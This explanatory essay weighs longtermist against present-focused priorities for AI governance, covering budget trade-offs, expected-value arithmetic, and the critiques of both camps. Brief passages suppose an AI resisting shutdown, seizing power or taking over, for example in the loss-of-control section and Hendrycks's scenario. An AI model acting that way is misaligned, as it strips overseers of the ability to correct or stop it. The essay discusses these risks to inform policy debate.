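# What evidence could settle the dispute between longtermist and present-focused priorities for AI governance

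## What the dispute is about and what would count as settling it

AI governance is the laws, standards, public agencies and company rules that people use to try to steer how AI is built and used. The people who work on it disagree about which risks should come first. Some give priority to preventing existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them draw on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that this is the most important consideration in the most important decisions. Others take a present-focused view and put the harms AI is causing now or will soon cause, such as discrimination by automated systems and loss of privacy, ahead of risks to the far future.

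The dispute is some years old, but it became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that the letter also drew sharp criticism from researchers working on the dangers of AI, who objected that it focused on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already doing.

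### One budget, two uses

Suppose a regulator has a fixed budget and two teams that could use it. The first team audits automated decisions. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes what such work can find. In 2019 researchers examined an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs, not medical need. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. With a closer measure of need, the share of Black patients among those picked would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

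The second team tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before companies release them. It checks whether a model could, for example, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. This team's successes are much harder to count because they are disasters that do not happen.

Britain has faced a version of this choice. In February 2025 ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days after the renaming, Peter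 Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that his department handled bias "in other places", and named a grant scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The government has committed far more money to the institute than to the fairness scheme. In its research budget, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised £120 million more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The fairness scheme gave four projects a little over £465,000 in total (DSIT, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2025). One team wrote eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, changed only the names, and had language models rank them 200 times per job. The models showed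 racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. For example, one model favoured women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post.

The scheme was only part of British spending on fairness, and nothing in the budget shows that the institute's funds came out of it. The institute is not a longtermist body either, since its remit includes fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which hurt people alive today.

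### Four questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

That mixed remit is a first sign that the usual names for the camps, "near-term" and "long-term", fit badly. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the names run together four separate questions:

- When do the effects on society arise?
- How capable is the AI system that causes them?
- How certain and well understood are they?
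- How extreme are they?

A biased lending model is "near-term" on all four counts: it exists, it is doing harm this year, researchers understand the harm fairly well, and the damage falls well short of extinction. A runaway superintelligence is the opposite on each count. Many cases are mixed. For example, today's systems could entrench inequality for generations, or slowly change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on these lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI because so few others were studying them.

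AI catastrophes could happen soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. The study counted at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is a much lower threshold than extinction. Still, someone who cared only about what happens by 2030 would have reason to worry about most of these risks.

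Bristow and colleagues find both labels inaccurate. Bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" understates them, while trouble in controlling AI systems may do serious harm within a decade. They also identify many more than two camps, including security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries whose concerns neither stereotype covers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences instead of by when they are expected to occur. Urgency depends partly on how long useful action remains possible, so a harm that has not yet happened can be urgent.

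Mixing up the four questions leads people to answer arguments that nobody made. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who in 2016 tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on their coming soon. The two men disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to start work on the problem already, and no survey about when superhuman AI would arrive could have decided that.

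AI safety and AI ethics researchers form two communities that mostly keep to themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields, and it classified 95.4% as disengaged from the other side. Neither figure measures disagreement, since a paper on error rates in credit scoring, for example, has no particular reason to discuss extinction. About half of the researchers with two or more papers in Roytburg and Miller's data had used keywords from both fields.

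### The choice as arithmetic

A formula makes it easier to see where the regulator's advisers part ways:

**Value of a policy = the sum, over all outcomes, of (change in probability × people affected × harm to each × moral weight of each)**

A lower chance of harm counts as a benefit. Moral weight is how much a harm or benefit to one person counts relative to the same harm or benefit to another. If an outcome affects groups of people with different moral weights, the effect on each group is a separate term in the sum.

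Evidence can inform these terms to very different degrees. The change in probability is an entirely empirical question, but it is very hard to study when the outcome has never occurred. Researchers cannot, for example, run a trial to compare how often extinction happens with and without model testing. They can count the people affected who are alive now, but must forecast how many might live later. Harm is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure lost earnings or days in hospital, but deciding how many wrongful job refusals are as bad as one death requires judgement. Surveys can establish what moral weights people give, but not whether those weights are right.

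In a numerical example, policy A is certain to prevent 1,000 deaths this year, while policy B costs the same and slightly lowers the chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering that chance by 1.25 in 10 million saves 8 billion × 0.000000125 = 1,000 present lives in expectation, meaning on average over many such gambles. If B lowers the chance by more than that, it saves more present lives in expectation than A, without counting future generations. Some defenders of catastrophe policy rely on this possibility.

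Suppose the cut is only 1 in 100 million. B then saves 80 present lives in expectation and falls 920 short. If each future life counts as much as a present one, B still does more expected good when more than about 92 billion future lives are at stake (920 divided by 1 in 100 million). If each counts for a tenth as much, the number needed is 920 billion.

| Cut in the chance of extinction under B | Present lives saved in expectation | Future lives, at full weight, that B needs to beat A |
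|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | None |
| 1.25 in 10 million | 1,000 | Any at all (a tie on present lives) |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | More than 92 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | More than about 10 trillion |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

Longtermists argue for entering very large numbers in the last column, at full weight. Someone who thinks a person who never exists has lost nothing will enter zero.

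Other values fit the formula too. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the view that the worst-off members of society have first claim on help. If a badly off person counts five times as much as anyone else, and everyone Policy A saves is badly off, A is worth 5,000. But extinction would kill the badly off as well. If they are a tenth of humanity, the weighted population is 11.2 billion. Counting only present lives, B then does more good than A if it cuts the risk by more than about 4.5 in 10 million, which is 3.6 times the reduction needed without the weighting.

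A person may hold that a state must put right the wrongs its own systems commit, whatever the total harms and benefits. No estimate of extinction risk will change that person's mind, because they object to deciding the matter by adding up harms and benefits.

### What "settle" means

A result settles the dispute if it would change or firmly establish the ranking of policies for both sides, without requiring either side to change its values.

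Suppose one adviser counts only people now alive, and another also counts a trillion future people at full weight. The first prefers B if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 in 10 million. The second prefers B if the cut is more than about 1 in a billion (1,000 divided by 1.008 trillion). Solid evidence that the cut is above the higher threshold would lead both to choose B, and solid evidence that it is below the lower one would lead both to choose A. Between the thresholds, they can agree on every fact and still rank the policies in opposite orders. For example, even an excellent study that narrowed the estimated cut from "somewhere between nothing and 1 in a million" to "about 1 in 100 million" would leave the first adviser choosing A and the second choosing B.

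Evidence about present harms can settle the matter just as well. If a careful evaluation found that Policy A prevents 50 deaths rather than 1,000, the 80 present lives that Policy B saves would be enough to justify it, and both advisers would switch the money to model testing. If the audits turned out to prevent far more deaths than anyone had thought, both advisers' thresholds would rise.

What kind of evidence to look for depends on what kind of statement is in dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of arguments about AI risk into types, a method they then apply to what guests on a podcast said. Applied to the regulator's choice, the types look like this:

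- A factual premise is about how things are now: this hiring tool ranks identical CVs differently when the names change. Collecting data can clear it up.
- A forecast is about how things will be: within three years a model will be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Time will tell, possibly too late to be of use.
- A causal premise links an action to a consequence: testing models before release makes a catastrophe less likely. Experiments and past cases can bear on it.
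- An evaluative premise is about what is good or what matters more: a death this year counts for more than a life that might begin in 2300. More data is unlikely to bring people together on it, though they may still strike a bargain.

Koçak and colleagues add definitions as a fifth type, and in this dispute a definition can shape priorities without anyone noticing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a research community that takes "AI safety" to mean the prevention of catastrophe. That community ranks projects on present harms lower before anyone has compared their value with that of other projects. Once the two sides spell out what they mean by the term, they can see whether any disagreement remains.

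Real arguments usually mix the types. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) makes a causal claim in the title, that one set of worries draws attention from another. The article's summary adds a factual claim, that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Anyone could check that record, though it would take time. The accuracy of those predictions is a crux for Ball (a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion) only if a better record would lead him to rank the risks differently.

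## The longtermist case

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill popularized longtermism in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what people do now can change how those lives go. If all three premises are true, a policy that slightly improves the prospects of everyone yet to live may do more good than one that greatly helps people living now.

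The first premise is that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*). Toxic waste that poisons a child in the year 2500 does as much harm as if it poisoned a child today. This premise rules out pure time preference, which is valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, concede that even a modest yearly discount of that kind would defeat their argument.

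The second and third premises are empirical, and the third contains two separate claims. The argument also needs some evaluative assumptions that short versions leave out.

| Premise | Type | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit counts the same whenever it comes | Evaluative | A good argument for giving later people less weight |
| The absence of good future lives is a loss (needed mainly for extinction) | Evaluative | A good argument that nobody is worse off for never existing |
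| A small chance of a huge benefit is worth its size times its probability | Evaluative | A good argument for ignoring very small chances |
| The future could hold vastly many people | Forecast | Evidence that large future populations are next to impossible |
| Events in the coming decades could fix the course of the future for a very long time | Forecast | Evidence that such events are extremely unlikely, or that their effects fade |
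| Money and laws can change the chance of those events | Causal | Evidence that the measures fail or backfire |

Only the last three rows are open to data.

### How many people the future could hold

Greaves and MacAskill begin with how long humanity might last. Humans have survived for over 200,000 years, which suggests that if only natural causes threatened them, they would last at least another 87,000 on average. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Greaves and MacAskill then take six scenarios from earlier work and multiply the duration of each by the number of lives it could support per century.

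| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

"Digital minds" here are conscious AI systems. The top row, 10¹⁴, is 100 trillion lives, or about 12,500 for every person now alive.

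Nobody knows which row is right, so Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number of future lives, an average weighted by probability. Large scenarios dominate this average. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. If someone expects ten billion lives per century for a million years, giving a 1% chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the average about a hundredfold.

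Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the biological Solar System scenario would alone produce that number. For readers who distrust speculation about space, they also run the argument with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which assigns zero probability to both space settlement and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper also reaches 10¹⁴, but by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century.

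Anyone who estimates a much smaller expected number of future people has to be almost certain that humanity will not last, which is itself a bold forecast. Some critics argue that a high risk of extinction in every future century would keep the expected number down.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their example of the most good that money can do in the near term. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, which is the figure any alternative has to beat.

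For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction over the coming century, deliberately below the 1–10% that they take to be the usual range of expert judgement. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. This would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100 spent. Multiplied by 100 trillion lives, that is an expected 100 lives saved per $100.

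The pandemic figure is based on a 1 in 22,000 chance that a pandemic causes human extinction over the next century, and on the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that chance by 1%. The asteroid figure is for finding the last undetected large asteroids near Earth.

| Spending | Lives per $100, main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
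|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparation | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main and low estimates, every intervention in the table beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, only AI safety spending does. The longtermist case on that estimate therefore depends on the AI figures, which have the weakest scientific support in the table, while the asteroid figures have the strongest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how much AI safety spending achieves.

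Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bednets unless those numbers are too high by a factor of more than 4,000. If the 0.1% risk is right, bednets do better only if $1 billion prevents fewer than 1 in 400,000 catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which their argument fails. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and the spending removes only 0.001% of that risk, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that others disagree.

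The AI row also shows that the case for AI safety depends little on humanity settling space. If each $100 reduces risk by one in a trillion, AI safety matches bednets once 25 billion lives are at stake, about three times the present population. At that rate, AI safety ranks first whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10⁴⁵. The estimate that most needs testing is how much risk a given sum removes.

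That estimate is also the one most likely to have changed since 2021. Greaves and MacAskill based it partly on how neglected the problem was, as the only major foundation with a key focus on it spent less than $30 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute alone had £66 million in 2025/26. Greaves and MacAskill expect the best projects to be funded first, so that later money does less, and they are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if a tenth of world output already went to protecting the long-term future.

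### Weak and strong, minimal and expansive

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, use the weak form of longtermism, which treats the long-term future as one key priority among several. Greaves and MacAskill define the strong form as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from about a hundred years on.

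The longtermist argument chiefly concerns the decisions of a society or donor free to spend money on any cause, and of a person choosing a career. An agency with a legal duty to enforce discrimination law does not have that freedom, so the argument applies more directly to the ministers who set its budget.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, wrote the other well-known book on the subject, *The Precipice* (2020). According to a commenter on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord treats existential risk as "a" global priority, not the only one, and suggests spending about 0.1% of GDP on it. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good; many longtermists belong to it.) The post proposes giving the entire far future no more than half the weight in any decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk,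 objected that no utilitarian calculation would produce a weight of one half, because if future lives count by number at all, they will count for far more than the present.

Giving the far future half the weight in a decision is different from giving it half the budget, a point that another commenter credits to Ord. Suppose one policy does 10 units of good for the far future and none for the present, a second does the reverse, and a third does 8 units for each. Splitting the budget evenly between the first two yields 5 units for each period. A regulator who weighs both periods equally would spend the whole budget on the third policy, which yields 8 units for each.

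*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) distinguishes two forms of longtermism by how widely they apply. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct far more resources to reducing existential risks from technology, which might take less than 2% of world GDP. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many other ways to improve the far future, that doing so is the main consideration in nearly every decision anyone makes, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world GDP already went to that goal.

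Greaves and Tarsney think the usual argument supports only the minimal view. The expansive view depends on guesses about long causal chains. Better schooling, for example, might lead a country's voters to demand better pandemic policy. Faster economic growth might shorten a dangerous period, or bring powerful AI before anyone is ready for it.

Minimal longtermism is enough to justify testing frontier models for catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't help decide how to regulate credit scoring. Someone who finds it absurd that the far future should guide everyday choices has rejected only expansive longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that if reducing a few existential risks is the only effective way to improve the far future, it may be clearer to talk about existential risk and drop the word "longtermism".

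### From the argument to AI governance

Most of what people do leaves no predictable trace a thousand years later. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they call persistent states, conditions that last an extremely long time once the world enters them. If the world could soon enter a better or a worse persistent state, then an action that changes the odds now should have a lasting effect. Critics doubt that anyone can predict such effects. Longtermists care so much about AI because they see three ways it could put the world into a bad persistent state.

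The first is extinction, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. AI could contribute by helping someone design a pathogen, which is a reason to test models before release and to prepare for pandemics.

The second risk is loss of control. An AI system far more capable than people would find resources useful for almost any goal and would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It might therefore take power and eliminate or permanently suppress humanity. The corresponding research agenda is to make AI do what its developers intend.

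The third is lock-in. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader whose country builds superintelligent AI first. An AI police force prevents rebellion and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI with the same goals, which can copy itself and never ages. To prevent this, longtermists favour cooperation between countries and companies, and checks on anyone who might use AI to seize power. Lock-in also matters to many people who see no loss in lives that never begin, because a large population exists either way and only the quality of its lives differs.

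Longtermists have recently moved towards this third worry. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives several reasons. Models have turned out to understand vague human instructions fairly well, which makes wholly alien goals seem less likely. AI has advanced quickly, but not overnight, so ambitious people have time to plan how to control it, while governments may not have time to respond. She also finds the US government unusually hostile to safety legislation. But she suspects that part of the shift has happened because more people accept the danger of concentrated power than the danger of extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise it whatever the merits.

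MacAskill replied to her that he puts the chance of some event by 2100 stopping Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%, but the chance of one meaningfully affecting the long-term value of civilisation above 50%. He adds that the second figure is lower if the effect has to be predictable. He also reported a survey from a February 2026 summit on existential security. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests) second, but only 16 people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what longtermists in general think.

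Some measures help against all three dangers. Hutchinson mentions protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which someone who cares only about the next ten years could also support.

### Whose future counts

MacAskill's first figure is so low partly because he expects that an AI that took control from humanity would, in essentially all cases, settle space itself. The future would still be vast, but AI would control it instead of humans. He thinks the human species would probably survive such a takeover, since keeping some people alive would take an AI almost no resources.

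Longtermist calculations already allow for non-human successors. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, and the largest totals in their population table come from digital minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, now standard, is the end of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its potential. Under this definition, human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if AI systems count as such life and flourish.

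Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that this view is dangerous because utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs.

The population table shows how this could happen. Keeping humans safely in charge of an Earth-only future yields 10¹⁴ lives. Handing control to AI might kill everyone, but if it adds even a 1% chance of 10⁴⁵ happy digital lives, it is worth 10⁴³ lives in expectation. Someone who only adds up wellbeing would hand over control. In Hendrycks's scenario, the public votes to limit the power of AIs, and utilitarians who regard the vote as a harmful lock-in then release AIs capable of taking over.

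Hendrycks's logic is sound if AI minds can be happy and only total wellbeing counts. His evidence that people would act on it is weaker. He points to the many people with ties to effective altruism in senior jobs at AI companies, but concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they believe morally better AI would replace it. This is Critch's own estimate, not a survey result. Asking AI company staff about the trade-off directly in an anonymous poll would be a better test.

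Hendrycks quotes Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Two months before Hendrycks's essay appeared, Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), called the destruction of humanity by misaligned AI "certainly a serious risk".

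Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in the comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post that recommended his essay. One pointed out that their movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in charge, because AIs may feel nothing, may suffer, or may build a poor future. Another commenter argued that anyone who wants flourishing AI must still work out how to control its goals, since a misaligned system would pursue something arbitrary rather than wellbeing. A third doubted this because an AI built to maximise its own wellbeing might do so very well and wipe out humans in the process.

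These replies mostly dispute the facts and do not refute Hendrycks's conditional claim. Both sides currently want AI that people can control, but better evidence that AI systems can have good lives would widen the disagreement. If AI minds turned out to be happy and safe to put in charge, a strict utilitarian could lose the main reason for keeping humans in control, but Hendrycks's reason would still apply.

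One commenter did challenge Hendrycks's values, objecting that he rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, even though impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. Critics on the forum said it would favour people of one's own sex or race, and that its founding paper gives the family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. Eigenism also seems to give very little weight to people living a million years from now, since hardly anyone alive has a close connection to them. If so, the reasoning against replacing humans with AI also undermines the first premise of longtermism.

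## The case for putting current harms first

People who want AI governance to put current harms first have at least four reasons. Some think people whom AI systems have already wronged have a stronger claim than people who may never exist. Others want policy to follow demonstrated harm, or expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary regulation to keep up. Others think talk of catastrophe serves the companies that build AI. Critics often treat these arguments as one, but evidence against one may not weaken the others.

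### Justice for people already wronged

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause cited a paper on the dangers of language models. The paper's authors, who included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The statement describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

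When the state wrongfully arrests someone, it owes that person compensation and an end to the practice that led to the arrest, even if the same money could do more good elsewhere. Nobody has yet wronged a person who might live in the year 3000, and on some views nobody can wrong a person by failing to bring them into existence.

Alex Hanna of DAIR and Bender list many such wrongs in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2024), including discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, and the traumatic, badly paid work of labelling toxic material. Many of the victims were already poor or heavily policed, so anyone who puts the worst-off first has a further reason to act.

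Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason and compared them to Magic 8 Balls. AI progress has since made that claim outdated, but the justice argument does not depend on it, because even a very crude program can cause injustice. The two still reject warnings of extinction. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, May 2026) criticizes a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders.

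Living people also have a claim not to be killed. If a company's work carries a real chance of catastrophe, the company is imposing that risk on 8 billion people who never agreed to it. Strong evidence of such a risk would weaken the justice argument for auditing benefit systems before testing frontier models, even if possible future people are given no weight. Evidence that audits rarely lead to compensation or better practice would also weaken it.

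### Letting demonstrated harm guide policy

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously. They object on evidential grounds to how longtermists weigh those risks.

One objection is that the probability of AI reaching human level by 2030 comes from expert opinion, not from repeated observation like the probability of a coin landing heads. Multiplying that opinion by trillions of future lives makes it look more precise than it is. Loi and colleagues also object that many forecasters treat the arrival of human-level AI as given, when governments could choose to promote or prevent it.

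Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists favour risks that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate against existential threats. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one that begins with misaligned AI, but acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show how much a bias towards easily modelled risks distorts priorities.

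AlgorithmWatch prefers work whose results people can check. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it studied language models' safeguards against election misinformation and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can fix that fault, and researchers can then repeat the test.

The distinction between the two kinds of probability is sound, but it does not show that current harms should come first. Nobody has observed how often rights violations lead to the collapse of civilisation either. Waiting for demonstrated harm works well when the first cases are small and reversible, as when an employer withdraws a biased hiring tool, but after an extinction nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Evidence short of catastrophe could therefore weaken this argument, for example if a trial showed that AI helped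 novices complete the hard steps in making a pathogen, or if an AI system escaped its operators' control in ordinary use.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, proposes splitting the risk into three factors: the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus. Tests of language models cannot establish whether such a virus is feasible, which is a question for biologists. Benthall adds that if the virus is feasible, somebody may eventually make it without AI, so the world needs better public health institutions regardless. That is a good reason to fund them, but the danger also depends on how many people could make the virus. If AI raised that number from a few hundred specialists to a million amateurs, the risk would be much greater.

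### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, base their case on a forecast, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. They do not mean it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

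Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. A model that reads medical scans well in a laboratory still has to become a product, satisfy regulators and fit into a hospital's routine. They therefore expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, which would leave governments time to learn from mistakes. The journalist Derek Thompson describes a historical pattern of early "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining.

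If this forecast is right, AI's main dangers, such as growing inequality, resemble those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make those problems worse.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal does not have to redesign a company's workflow before launching an attack. It replies to Thompson, who thinks the danger justifies restricting what companies may release. The paper prefers resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. That would mean helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

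Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions partly on practical grounds. Control of nuclear weapons depends on enriched uranium being hard to get, while the techniques for building AI are well known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition to such software was rough and that a new transition could be too.

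Their position has continued to develop. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure AI's benefits, its harms and its progress towards automating AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say institutions need serious reform. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

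Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would prove them wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change, both groups agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best humans but faster and at lower cost. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. In November 2026, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

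Even if AI spreads as slowly as forecast, ordinary regulation will not cope if legislators move more slowly still. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply to Thompson that the US government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and protection for safety researchers. Records of government spending on resilience, and of whether successful attacks become rarer, would test this part of the case.

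Some critics of the industry reject the label "normal", as Watters (2026) did in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. People can also support the justice argument while expecting AI to change society very quickly.

### Who benefits from talk of catastrophe

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent. She says they lobby to regulate themselves so that courts cannot hold them liable under existing laws. She calls the result "regulatory capture", where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalyptic story about AI is a marketing scheme to seize resources and power.

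Loi and colleagues explain how AI companies could benefit financially from warning about superintelligence. If it remains controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Either way, the warnings cost them nothing in the near term, whereas a ruling that a product discriminates could be expensive. Benthall notes that the warnings of September 2026 came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

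Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes a different argument, based on the field's origins. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) traces the field to people who hoped that advanced technology would fill the universe with digital "posthumans". Torres reads Nick Bostrom's original idea of existential risk as implying that never building that technology would itself be a catastrophe. The early researchers therefore looked for a safe way to build superintelligence instead of trying to ban it. If Torres is right, the field's founding aims suited companies that wanted to build such systems, whatever its members intended. But many people who now warn of catastrophe call for bans or pauses, so the history is a poor guide to what they want today.

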